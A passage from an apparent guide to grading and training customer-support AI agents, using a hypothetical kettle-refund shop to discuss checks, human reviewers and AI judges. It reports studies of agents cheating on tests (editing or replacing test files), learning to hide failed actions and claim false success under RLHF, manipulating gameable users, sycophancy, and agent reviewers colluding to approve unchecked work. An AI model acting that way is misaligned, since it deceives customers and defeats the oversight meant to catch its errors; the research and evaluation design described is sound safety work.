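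CAISI reports that failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. Every model tried to guess the answer to at least one Cybench puzzle, and none succeeded. Some edited the SWE-bench test files, which didn't affect their scores because the scoring system restores the files before grading. SWE-Lancer, another coding test, lacked that protection. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could replace SWE-Lancer's tests with one that always passes and score 100% without solving any tasks.

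CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends removing leftover files and code histories, and stating the rules in the task. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline. It also found that AI reviewers spot shortcuts more reliably when given the intended solution.

The shop would face the same problem if it replayed old tickets in its simulated copy. The payment records might still contain the employee's original refund, so an agent that did nothing would pass. A note reading "photo fine, refunded $40" would reveal the employee's decision. The shop has to reset every record to its state when the ticket arrived. It also has to give each of the eight attempts in a group its own copy, or the agent could find a refund from an earlier attempt.

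### A second check outside training

Any search for leaks will miss some, so the shop should keep a second check that never affects the reward. For coding tasks, CAISI suggests hidden tests that use different values from the tests the agent can see, which would expose an agent that had written the expected answers into its code. The shop's second check could compute refunds from its accounts ledger, using code by a different programmer, on tickets that it never uses for training. If the pass rate rises on the training check but not on the second, someone should read the tickets on which the two disagree. The shop should also avoid using the second check too often, because if it always keeps the version of the agent that scores best there, the agent will gradually adapt to that check too.

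Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, rechecked 84 recorded passes on professional tasks. They tested whether the original grader gave the same result again, whether the answers came from traceable work, whether the agent's claims of success were true, and whether the result held over five runs. Only 19 passes (22.6%) met all four conditions. The other 65 weren't necessarily wrong, because an agent that solves a task in three of five runs fails the last condition even if the recorded pass was sound. On a second benchmark, 42.2% of 180 passes met all four conditions, and instability was the main reason for failure.

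### What happens after the ticket closes

Some errors show up only later. Suppose the customer's bank had cancelled the card she used to buy the kettle. The processor would still list the refund as processed and all four conditions would hold, but she would never get the money. The shop would find out when she wrote again or disputed the charge.

Later outcomes are closer to what the shop wants, but they are a poor way to judge single tickets. Suppose 60% of customers with a failed ticket contact the shop again within a week, as do 5% of customers with a resolved ticket, who may have a new question. That makes 1,200 repeat contacts from 2,000 failed tickets and 400 from 8,000 resolved ones. The other 800 customers with failed tickets gave up or went elsewhere, so if the shop counted every ticket without a repeat contact as resolved, its false accept rate would be 40%.

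Outside events can also distort the result. If a courier strike doubled the repeat-contact rate for resolved tickets from 5% to 10%, the share of all tickets with no repeat contact would drop from 84% to 80%. Correcting this share with the old error rates would make the agent's success rate appear to fall from 80% to 73%, although the agent hadn't changed. The usual protection is an A/B test, which randomly assigns tickets to the old and new versions in the same week, so that the strike affects both. Anthropic notes that such tests take days or weeks and reveal little about why a result changed.

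It would also be dangerous to reward an agent only for reducing repeat contacts, since it could do so by refunding everyone who asks. Later outcomes are more useful for finding faults in the immediate check. If 40 customers a week disputed charges on tickets that the refund check had accepted, reviewers could read all 40 in four hours. These tickets would reveal faults like the cancelled card, but reviewers could not use them to estimate the false accept rate, because customers who dispute a charge are not a random sample.

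### What the records leave out

A correct end state is weak evidence of how the agent reached it. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for completed tasks in which the agent broke rules, for example by skipping a required policy check or giving the customer false information. According to *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, 27% to 78% of the successes that tau-bench reported contained such violations.

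Rates like these depend heavily on what counts as a violation. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found at least one violation in 48 of the 58 transcripts (83%) in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a perfect score on tau2-bench. One very common violation was writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message. The instructions forbade this, but it would matter little to a customer. Skipping an identity check before a refund is far more serious, yet the end state would look the same in both cases.

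Pass-or-fail scores also hide differences between failures. Kirgis and colleagues looked at 13 airline tasks in which the simulated customer pushes for something the policy forbids. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo scored about the same on the benchmark, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. The shop would be worse off with an agent that fails by giving away money than with one that fails by doing nothing.

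The payment record doesn't capture tone, so an agent that refunds the $40 but scolds the customer for careless unpacking passes the check. A program can partly check honesty by confirming that a quoted reference number exists, or by comparing a promised payment date with the bank's usual delay, but it can't cover every claim an agent might make in free text. Side effects are easy to detect when they change a record, and the fourth condition in the kettle check is there to detect them. But if the agent promises free delivery on the next order and never logs the promise, nothing in the database changes until the customer asks for the free delivery.

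## Feedback from users, reviewers and experts

Somebody has to read the conversation to find out whether the agent scolded a customer or promised free delivery without logging it. The shop can ask customers, paid reviewers, or subject experts such as a payments specialist.

| | Customer | Paid reviewer | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees | The conversation, and later whether the money arrived | Whatever the review screen displays | The full record, including payments |
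| Knows | What went wrong and what she asked for | The rubric and the general policy | Payment rules, exceptions and common faults |
| Costs | Nothing, but few customers leave a rating | Six minutes a ticket | More per hour, and often more time per ticket |
| Wants | Her money back, soon | Pay, and often a short queue | A correct verdict, and time for her main job |

Only the customer knows whether the agent's answer solved her problem, but her interests can differ from the shop's. She may give the agent one star for correctly refusing to refund worn shoes, or five stars for wrongly refunding them.

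The customers who leave ratings are also not a random sample. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* that users rarely give explicit feedback. Suppose 4% of the shop's customers with resolved tickets and 9% of those with failed tickets leave a rating. The shop would then get 320 ratings for resolved tickets and 180 for failed ones. Even if every rating were accurate, the agent would seem to succeed 64% of the time instead of 80%.

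Companies can also use signals people give unintentionally. Chang and colleagues recorded the mouse movements and, through webcams, the gaze of 59 crowd workers as they read a model's answers. Their reward model was 64% accurate with these signals and 55% with the text alone. A shop probably couldn't track its customers' gaze, but it could log whether they reopen a ticket.

Paid reviewers have no stake in the refund, but paying them per ticket rewards speed. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, paid people $3 for a correct verdict on an answer and $1.50 for a wrong one. The shop could do this only on test tickets mixed into the queue, because someone has to know the right verdict already.

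### What each form of feedback tells the agent

A rating, such as a thumbs-down on the kettle ticket, shows that something went wrong but not which of the 20 steps caused it. Ratings are still the easiest form of feedback to collect from customers, because customers have only one attempt to judge on a live ticket.

For a comparison, the shop needs two attempts at the same ticket, which it can get from its simulated copy. A reviewer picks the better one. Researchers usually model the choice like this:

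P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(G(A) − G(B))))

Here G is the total value of an attempt to the reviewer, and β measures how consistently the reviewer picks the better one. With β = 1 and a difference of 2, the reviewer picks the better attempt 88% of the time. Adding 10 to both values doesn't change that probability, so comparisons reveal only differences in value, no matter how many are collected. If neither attempt refunds the customer, the reviewer may prefer the more polite one, and the data won't show that both failed.

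A correction replaces the faulty part of an agent's output with a better version. In *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (2026), two staff members independently accepted, edited or rejected each finding in an agent's reports on ten scholars, and could add findings the agent had missed. Edits like these show where the agent went wrong and what it should have written. But a correction to the final reply alone doesn't show earlier errors, such as a payment call that failed ten steps before.

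A written comment can give the reason, for example "check that the refund went through before you confirm it". The shop can add it to the agent's instructions the same day, but training the weights on it is harder. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) is a study of feedback in the messages chatbot users write after an answer. Using the content of that feedback, as well as whether it was positive or negative, improved models on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

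Demonstrations are the most laborious form of feedback. An employee resolves the ticket in the simulated copy, and the agent learns to imitate the steps. The agent sees a complete solution, including actions it might never have tried, but it doesn't see how to recover from mistakes that the employee never makes.

### Three verdicts on one refund

In the earlier kettle order, the customer paid $25 by card and $15 by gift card. The agent reads the policy, checks her photo and refunds $25 to the card. Its refund call for the gift card returns an error, and it does not try again. It then apologises for the broken kettle and tells her she will have her $40 within five days.

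The customer gives five stars because the agent was kind and quick and promised her a full refund. A reviewer who sees only the final reply passes it but marks it down for not explaining where the money will go. The expert, who reads the full record, agrees with the decision to refund but fails the ticket because of the error on the gift card and the false reply.

An agent trained on the customer's rating would learn that this kind of reply works. Following the reviewer's comment could be worse, because the agent would promise $25 to the card and $15 to the gift card, which is just as false but sounds more reliable. The agent would learn to retry the call or admit the problem only from the expert's verdict.

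The customer could give a better verdict a week later, when she notices that $15 is missing, but by then her five-star rating may already be in the training data.

### How training can exploit what people miss

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually takes its rewards from a reward model trained on people's judgments. Earlier analyses of RLHF assumed that evaluators saw everything that had happened. Lang, Foote and colleagues worked out what an agent learns when evaluators see only part of it, in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024). In their model, evaluators imagine what might have happened, given what they can see, and base their score on the average value of those possibilities.

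Suppose a completed refund is worth 1 to the shop, a false promise of a refund 0, and an honest report of an error 0.4, since an employee can then fix it. When a reply mentions no error, the reviewer believes there is a 90% chance that the refund went through. She therefore scores the false promise at 0.9 on average and the honest report at 0.4, so the agent learns from training to hide errors. The honest report would score higher only if she put the chance of a completed refund below 40%.

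Lang and colleagues call this fault "deceptive inflation". They also describe "overjustification", in which the agent sacrifices real performance to look good. If the reviewer is too suspicious, for instance, the agent may fill its replies with details of every lookup. They proved that an agent that is best according to such feedback, but not in reality, must have at least one of these faults compared with a truly optimal agent that the feedback ranks lower. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the evaluator. The faults can arise even when evaluators reason sensibly from what they see, as they do in the model.

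*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the agent tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the failure. Users tended to give bad ratings when the agent mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip.

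In an experiment in a therapy-like setting, only 2% of users were "gameable", meaning they would reward the model for encouraging harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognise these users from their background and encouraged harm only with them. On standard tests for flattery and toxicity, it scored about the same as before training. If a shop handled 10,000 tickets a week and its agent mistreated 2% of customers in this way, there would be 200 such tickets, but a random sample of 1,000 would include only about 20, and averages would barely change.

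Williams and colleagues also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies about bookings, but the agent then more often steered users away from booking. Because the users were simulated, these results show what training can do if users respond this way, but not how many real customers would.

### Real evaluators, and a dispute about the evidence

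Wen and colleagues ran a study with real people. They used RLHF to train two seven-billion-parameter models, one to answer questions about long stories and one to write programs. For the story questions, they tried two reward models, one made for the task and one trained on general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, they based the reward on the two easiest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked code with a few simple tests.

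They then recruited 35 people through the freelance site Upwork, who had three minutes to judge each story answer, and ten students, who had ten minutes to judge each program. For 250 questions, each group judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. The answers were hardly more correct after training, but people approved more of them.

| Task | Rise in approval | False accept rate before training | After training |
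|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the model invented more convincing evidence to defend its wrong answers about stories. Its incorrect programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. If the false accept rate of the shop's reviewers rose by 24 points, as in the first row, they would count another 480 of the week's 2,000 failures as successes. The agent's apparent success rate would rise by 4.8 points with no real improvement.

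In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the code for Wen and colleagues' study. In the story task, the reward models never saw the story. The model being trained saw only the beginning, which in 86% to 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. It could rarely do better than guess and argue persuasively, so it learned to do that. According to the critique, Wen and colleagues regarded the limited information as part of the design.

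When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with full stories, a newer model and the general reward model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human evaluation, the version with the task-specific reward model or the programming experiment, though they found that about a third of the programming prompts had also been cut short.

The critique does not invalidate the human judgments. The evaluators did have the story, but they had only three minutes for a text that averaged about 5,000 tokens and takes roughly 15 minutes to read. The study is therefore good evidence that hurried people accept well-argued wrong answers, but weak evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such answers. The shop could accidentally repeat the study's training flaw if its reviewers see only final replies, because any reward model trained on their scores would also lack the facts needed to tell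 a real refund from an invented one.

### Thumbs-up data and the GPT-4o update

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on feedback from users, rather than paid evaluators, has misled people in real products. The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

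OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was the company's own early assessment, and it gave no figures for the effect of each change, so the case doesn't show how much harm the ratings did on their own.

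OpenAI didn't catch the problem before release, although some expert testers said that the new model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and users who tried the model in an A/B test liked it. The company had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead based on the user data. The A/B test relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up ratings that training had rewarded, so it was unlikely to reveal their bias. Random assignment can't correct a measure that favours flattery, although it does protect the shop's comparisons from outside events such as a courier strike.

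OpenAI afterwards decided that concerns about a model's behaviour could block a release even when A/B tests looked good. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted it had focused too much on short-term feedback and said it planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight. For the shop, that would mean asking the customer again once the refund should have arrived.

### Studies of people checking agents' work

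*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies in which people checked the work of an agent that operates a computer. People who saw a long list of the agent's steps, with summaries in between, missed small errors that had large effects. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and feel more confident, but it did not make them meaningfully more accurate.

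A display of an agent's work helps people more when it makes the error visible. In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), people checked finished tasks in either a chat log or a diagram of the workflow. In one task, the agent read a list of existing reviews but never used it to filter out old ones before updating a spreadsheet. The diagram showed the missing link between these steps, which was hard to notice in the spreadsheet. The diagram helped less when the agent treated an invented place as a real European location, because the steps were correct and only the fact was wrong.

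Experts miss errors too. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after errors had been planted in some of the ratings. They caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. With the same error rates, the shop's reviewers would reject 88 of the 200 failures among 1,000 tickets, along with 80 of the 800 successes. They would report a success rate of 83%, close to the true 80%, but that wouldn't show that their individual verdicts were fit for training. Nearly half of the tickets they rejected would be fine, and more than half of the failures would get through.

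Specialists may also disagree. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics checked 40 data analyses by AI agents for major errors, with three reviewers per analysis. Their agreement was 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Turning such split verdicts into a training signal requires its own statistical methods.

### When reviewers run out of time

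Even good reviewers become less useful if there is more work than they can review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company set out to use AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before it goes into the product.

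The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved twice as many as before without commenting. By the end of the period, AI reviewers covered 84% of pull requests.

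The company didn't see a matching drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes stayed flat or fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with bug fixes than with new features. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden decline, but these measures miss many defects and long-term maintenance problems. The data also come from a single company with unusually generous AI budgets. Public projects show a similar lack of human checking. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Duma et al., 2026) found that many AI-written pull requests got no review, and that people often steered the agent instead of independently judging its code.

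If the shop grew in the same proportions, it would have 31,000 tickets a week and 150 hours of reviewing. To keep reading 10% of tickets, reviewers would have to finish each in 2.9 minutes, or less than nine seconds per step. It would be better to keep spending six minutes on each ticket and read 1,500 of them, or 4.8%. The precision of the measured success rate depends far more on the number of randomly chosen tickets than on their share of the total, so 1,500 careful reviews would give a more precise figure than the original 1,000. However, more individual failures would go unread.

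### Better conditions for a verdict

The most direct way to fix a partial view is to show reviewers the full record. If checking payments and policy as well as the transcript takes 12 minutes a ticket, the shop's reviewers can handle 500 tickets a week instead of 1,000, and the margin of error on the success rate grows from about 2.5 percentage points to 3.5. That is a reasonable trade, because reading more tickets doesn't help reviewers who can't see that the gift card refund failed.

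When full records cost too much, Lang and colleagues suggest mixing a few full-view judgments with many cheaper partial ones. They also tried adjusting the training to account for what evaluators can't see. This led to the best behaviour in three of four toy cases, though they attribute one of the three to luck. The adjustment requires knowing what evaluators believe about the hidden parts, which the shop would have to guess.

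Matching tickets to experts makes most sense when a general reviewer lacks specific knowledge, as with split payments. The shop shouldn't expect a specialist to settle every question, because the statisticians agreed only weakly.

Asking reviewers about facts instead of overall impressions can make their verdicts more consistent. Reviewers could answer whether both refunds went through, whether the photo shows the right kettle, and whether the reply claims anything that the record contradicts. *SecondChance* (2026) used a similar method on customer-service conversations. Reviewers got the conversation, tool calls and policy, judged each action by what the agent knew at the time, and could answer "Unsure". Two of its authors, working separately, agreed on all 60 answers. They reviewed only ten conversations and had practised on a pilot set, so ordinary reviewers would probably agree less.

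Reviewers should record their judgments before they see any automatic score. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), one author reviewed 90 transcripts with the automatic labels visible and confirmed every label in a single step for 67 of them. The reported 100% agreement on whether the agent's answers were correct came entirely from those 67 transcripts.

Factual questions cover only the problems that someone thought to ask about. A form with only factual questions would have given the GPT-4o testers nowhere to report their sense that something was off, so the shop should include a field for free comments and have someone read them.

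## Feedback from other AI systems

The shop's reviewers can read 1,000 of the week's 10,000 transcripts, and its refund check doesn't measure whether a reply was kind or made a false promise. An AI judge could read the other 9,000. In *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026), a mid-sized open model on one workstation took about ten seconds per transcript. Those transcripts had about six steps, and the shop's may be longer, but at 30 seconds each, one such machine could read all 9,000 in 75 hours.

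Developers began to use AI feedback widely after Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI in 2022. In that method, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles. A model also picks the better of two answers, and these choices are used as training data. In 2023, Google researchers reported that AI preferences worked about as well as human ones for training a model to summarise. The same year, a judge built on GPT-4 agreed with over 80% of human votes on which of two chatbot answers was better, according to *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025).

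Most designs use a single judge to score each transcript. A panel combines the verdicts of several judges, usually by majority vote. A critic writes comments, such as a note that a gift card refund failed and needs another try. Peer agents work on the same task and can influence each other through the work they share, even if nobody asks them to grade it.

### Turning a rubric into a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write a separate rubric of 7 to 20 items for each training question. A judge can answer each item with yes or no, without looking at the others. Essential items have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Items about common mistakes, called pitfalls, have a weight of 0.9, and an answer earns those points by avoiding the mistake. The reward is:

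reward = (total weight of the items satisfied) / (total weight of all items)

Take the split-payment kettle ticket again, in which the $15 refund to the gift card failed but the agent promised the customer her full $40. A judge with the full record could score the ticket like this:

| Item | Weight | Evidence | Satisfied? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each payment method received its full refund | 1.0 | Payment record | No | 0 |
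| The agent checked the policy and the photo before refunding | 0.7 | Steps | Yes | 0.7 |
| The reply claims nothing that the records contradict (pitfall) | 0.9 | Reply and payment record | No | 0 |
| The reply states how much goes to each payment method | 0.3 | Reply | No | 0 |
| The reply is polite and apologises | 0.3 | Reply | Yes | 0.3 |

The ticket earns 1.0 of 3.2 points, a reward of 0.31. If the agent had told the customer that the $15 refund had failed and that a colleague would send it, it would have met every item except the first and earned 0.69. Training would therefore favour the honest reply over the false one.

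The shop should test the weights on bad attempts before training. An agent that checks the policy and the photo, apologises, and truthfully says it has issued no refund would still score 0.59. Raising the first item's weight from 1 to 5 would cut that to 0.26. The first item doesn't need a language model to grade it, since a program can read the payment record. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, concludes that rubric rewards complement computed checks rather than just replacing them.

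A judge can read the whole rubric and give one rating from 1 to 10 instead of adding up points. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results this way, although fixed weights are easier to inspect. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on medical questions and tested it on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The model scored 35.9% after training on rubric-based ratings, compared with 23.9% after training on ratings without a rubric. Much of the gain depended on good reference answers. When the model that wrote the rubrics had none, the score was 32.0%, about the same as after training on ratings from a judge with a reference answer but no rubric (31.7%).

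These gains may be partly specific to one judge. GPT-4o mini supplied the rewards and, in the main experiments, also graded the test, so the trained model may have learned what that judge scores highly. On a multiple-choice science test, the relative advantage over ratings without a rubric was at most 7%. The experiments covered single answers, not agents. But a fixed list of general criteria did worse than rubrics written for each question because it missed specific requirements, and that result probably carries over to the shop, where a gift card refund and a refused refund for worn shoes need different rubric items.

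### What the judge sees and what it checks

Mohammadi tested how much the evidence available to a judge matters, using a simulated refund desk. A script handled 100 requests correctly, and a program made 300 versions of these runs, each with one planted fault. In 200 of them, the fault left the final reply unchanged, for example when the agent issued a refund without checking that the customer was eligible.

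A judge that was given only the request and the reply rejected 34% to 76% of the transcripts with these hidden faults, depending on the type of fault. It rejected the matching correct transcripts just as often, because the text it read was identical, so it had not detected any of the faults. Mohammadi therefore recommends subtracting a judge's rejection rate on the correct originals from its rejection rate on the faulty versions. When the same model was given every step and told to check each one, it rejected all 200 transcripts with hidden faults and none of the 100 correct ones.

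The judge's instructions affected the results, as did the evidence it saw. In a later run, the model saw every step but had to judge only the reply, and it caught 69% of the hidden faults. Even the judge that checked each step rarely compared the reply with the record. It caught 9 of 50 invented promises, and eight of those nine had the same wording. It also accepted a reply in which the agent claimed to have cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the transcript. This is why the shop's rubric has a separate item for false claims, though Mohammadi didn't test whether such an item helps.

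On the kettle ticket, a judge given only the reply would probably score it as if the promise of $40 were true and the earlier steps were fine. It would give the false reply 0.91 and the honest one 0.69, so training would teach the agent to hide the failed refund.

Missing evidence can also make a judge reject good work. In *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), a study of banking agents, the first judge prompt left out an identity check that the bank's software had already run. The sheet for the human labelers also left it out, and the author later corrected nine of their 100 labels.

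A judge can also collect evidence itself. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) contrasts judges that rely on the text they receive with judges that plan checks, run tools and then decide. The shop's judge could look up both refunds in the payment system, with read-only access so that it can't issue one by mistake. It's simpler to have a program collect the facts first. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), the judge received the agent's report and a computed list showing which files' contents had reached the agent and which hadn't. The judge only had to decide whether the agent claimed to have read more than it had.

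Giving an AI judge more information doesn't always improve its judgments. Lù and colleagues had GPT-4o mini judge agents' attempts at web tasks using a screenshot of the final page, a text description of the page's structure, or both. When it accepted an attempt, it was right 64.5% of the time with the screenshot alone and 62.1% with both.

### Fixing the format and testing the judge

A program has to read the verdict, so the prompt should specify its format. The prompt in *AJ-Bench* (2026) asks for an analysis followed by one of two exact markers, for true or false, with nothing after it. For customer-support transcripts, *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) used fixed fields and required a quotation for every false claim. The quotation had to come from the agent's own messages, because customers often repeat what an earlier employee told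 them. The shop could also use a program to discard any quotation that isn't in the transcript.

The next step is to compare the judge with people on the same transcripts. For *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), three experts labelled 100 transcripts using the same information as the judge, without seeing its verdicts. Such a comparison shows whether the judge uses its evidence well, but not whether that evidence is sufficient. If the experts and the judge all saw only the kettle reply, they could agree perfectly and all miss the failed refund. The shop should also test the judge against experts who have the payment record.

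People disagree too, which limits how precisely anyone can measure a judge's accuracy. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), graduate students labelled 931 transcripts of agents using phones. Two students agreed on success or failure 88.4% of the time on average, and they discussed the other cases until they agreed on a label.

Simple agreement can make a judge look better than it is. A judge that accepted every ticket would agree with perfect reviewers on 80% of the shop's tickets. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

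κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 0 for the judge that accepts everything and 1 for a perfect judge. The shop's cheap grader, which accepts 15% of failures and rejects 10% of successes, would agree with perfect reviewers on 89% of tickets and have a kappa of 0.69. The two error rates are more useful than agreement or kappa because false accepts and false rejects affect training differently.

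The shop has to repeat the test whenever the agent changes, because a new version may make mistakes that the judge hasn't been tested on. It also has to repeat the test when anything about the judge changes, even the software that runs it. When Mohammadi reran the reply-only judge with the same model and prompt on a newer version of that software, its verdicts changed on 111 of 400 transcripts. The verdicts of the judge that checked each step changed on only eight. The shop can keep a fixed set of labelled transcripts for these tests and add recent ones as the agent changes.

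### How accurate judges are on agents' work

Developers who check their own judges often report high agreement with people. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of phone agents, the judge and human annotators agreed on task success in 97.0% of 100 transcripts, with a kappa of 0.94. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) reports kappas of 0.84 to 0.92 on separate subgoals, but it counted ambiguous cases as agreement. In *ParaAgent* (2026), the judge that supplied training rewards agreed with people on 89% of verdicts about quality, 83% about faithfulness and 81% about usefulness. That judge was tested on 100 transcripts of reference solutions, so these figures are weaker evidence of how it scores the bad attempts that occur in training.

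Lù and colleagues got worse results when they compared 12 judges on 1,302 transcripts of web agents, which six experts had labelled. When the most precise judge, based on GPT-4o, accepted an attempt, the experts agreed 69.8% of the time. It accepted 83.1% of the real successes. The benchmarks' own rule-based checks were right 83.8% of the time when they accepted an attempt, but they accepted only 55.9% of the successes.

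The 70% would not apply directly to the shop, because the web agents failed most of their tasks. If 30% of their attempts succeeded, the GPT-4o judge's false accept rate would be about 15%. With the same error rates and the shop's 80% success rate, about 96% of the tickets the judge accepted would be real successes. The judge would still accept about 300 of the shop's 2,000 weekly failures.

Many of these errors came from the judge accepting the agent's own account. In one case, the user wanted to buy a box of cereal. The agent put it in the cart and stopped, but the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it. Designers also have to decide whether a grader should read the agent's reasoning at all, because training can change what the agent writes there.

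*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* found the same weakness in customer service. It tested whether judges could tell false claims of success from real successes, using five models and several prompts. Given a random example of each, judges rated the false success as more suspicious less than 65% of the time with every combination of model and prompt, even when they had the full task specification. Guessing would score 50%. Judges rated transcripts with confident closing messages as more complete, whatever had happened.

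A simple program trained on word patterns did much better than the AI judges. When each method flagged the 10% of transcripts it rated most suspicious, the program caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. Half of the program's flags were false alarms, and it was much less accurate when switched from airline to retail conversations. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so newer models may do better.

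These results look much worse than Mohammadi's, probably because planted faults are easier to find than real ones. When Mohammadi let a real model run the refund desk, a rule-based checker flagged 13 of its 60 attempts. The judge that checked each step rejected only six of the 13, although it had rejected 44 of 50 planted faults in which the agent stopped early. In the seven it missed, the agent had looked up the order, stopped, and written a reply that made the case sound resolved.

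### Preferences for length, order and familiar style

Judges can also favour features unrelated to quality. *BabelJudge* (2026) lists biases towards longer texts and towards options in a certain position, and warns that these biases also affect judgments of agent transcripts.

An AI grader may treat length as a rough sign of quality because thorough answers are often long. An agent trained on its scores can learn to pad replies. A rubric reduces this incentive because an extra paragraph raises the score only if it satisfies an item. The shop can measure the bias by adding sentences that contain no new information to a reply and scoring it again.

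The order of replies matters only when a judge compares them. Suppose a judge can't tell two versions of the agent apart and picks the first reply 60% of the time. If the new version's reply always came first, that version would seem to win 60 to 40. Judging every pair in both orders would bring the result back to 50 to 50.

Researchers have also found that models rate their own writing more highly than other text. One possible reason is that text like a model's own is more predictable to it, and it gives predictable text higher scores. In GRPO, this bonus mostly cancels if all eight attempts at a ticket have a similar style. It doesn't cancel if the shop compares agents built on two different models, one of which is also the judge's model. Training can also gradually push the agent's style towards the judge's.

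### Why a panel can repeat one judge's mistakes

A panel helps only if its judges make different mistakes. Suppose three judges each accept 15% of failed tickets. If their errors were independent, a majority vote would accept about 6%, or roughly 120 of the week's 2,000 failures. If they all made the same errors, the vote would still accept 300.

Models on a panel are unlikely to make independent errors, because they learn from much of the same public text and often through similar training methods. They also usually read the same transcript, including any misleading sentence in it. Mohammadi sampled three verdicts per transcript from one model, which tripled the cost with no measurable gain. The majority vote missed 42 invented promises, and for 32 of them, none of the three verdicts was a rejection.

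Judge models from different companies may still make the same mistakes. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, confident closing messages swayed GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 alike, so high agreement between judges doesn't prove that they are right. The shop would probably gain more from a second judge that can check the payment record than from a second model that reads the same text. People can then audit the results and correct the errors that remain.

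### When a critic's comments are useful

A critic has to find the fault and explain it, which is a different skill from giving a verdict. Mohammadi's 14-billion-parameter judge detected 257 of the 300 faults but misclassified 74 of them. A comment based on such a mistake could lead the agent to fix the wrong thing.

A model can also help locate faults even when its pass-or-fail verdicts are useless. A smaller model, with eight billion parameters, rejected 397 of Mohammadi's 400 transcripts, but in 222 of the 297 faulty transcripts it rejected, it identified the exact step with the planted fault. The shop could use a model like this only on tickets that another grader has already found to be failures, to suggest where to look.

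### How shortcuts spread between agents

Agents that check each other's work may not be independent either. Rzeczpospolita's *Boty wchodzą ze sobą w zmowę*, a Polish newspaper article, describes an experiment by researchers at Stanford and Georgia Tech. In each series, a pair of agents did ten tasks, reviewed each other's results and shared a bonus for correct verdicts. The rules let agents approve work only after checking the full log, but the logs were too long to send. In 94% of the series, the agents at some point colluded to approve work without the evidence. Most of the work was correct, so many of these approvals were right, but they no longer provided a real check.

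Agents can also pick up shortcuts from work that another grader has accepted. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave coding agents problems with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. Vaid told them not to write code for specific test inputs and to report any problem they couldn't solve as specified. An agent could still cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected. In teams of 4 and 16, agents could read their teammates' earlier submissions, each labeled accepted or rejected.

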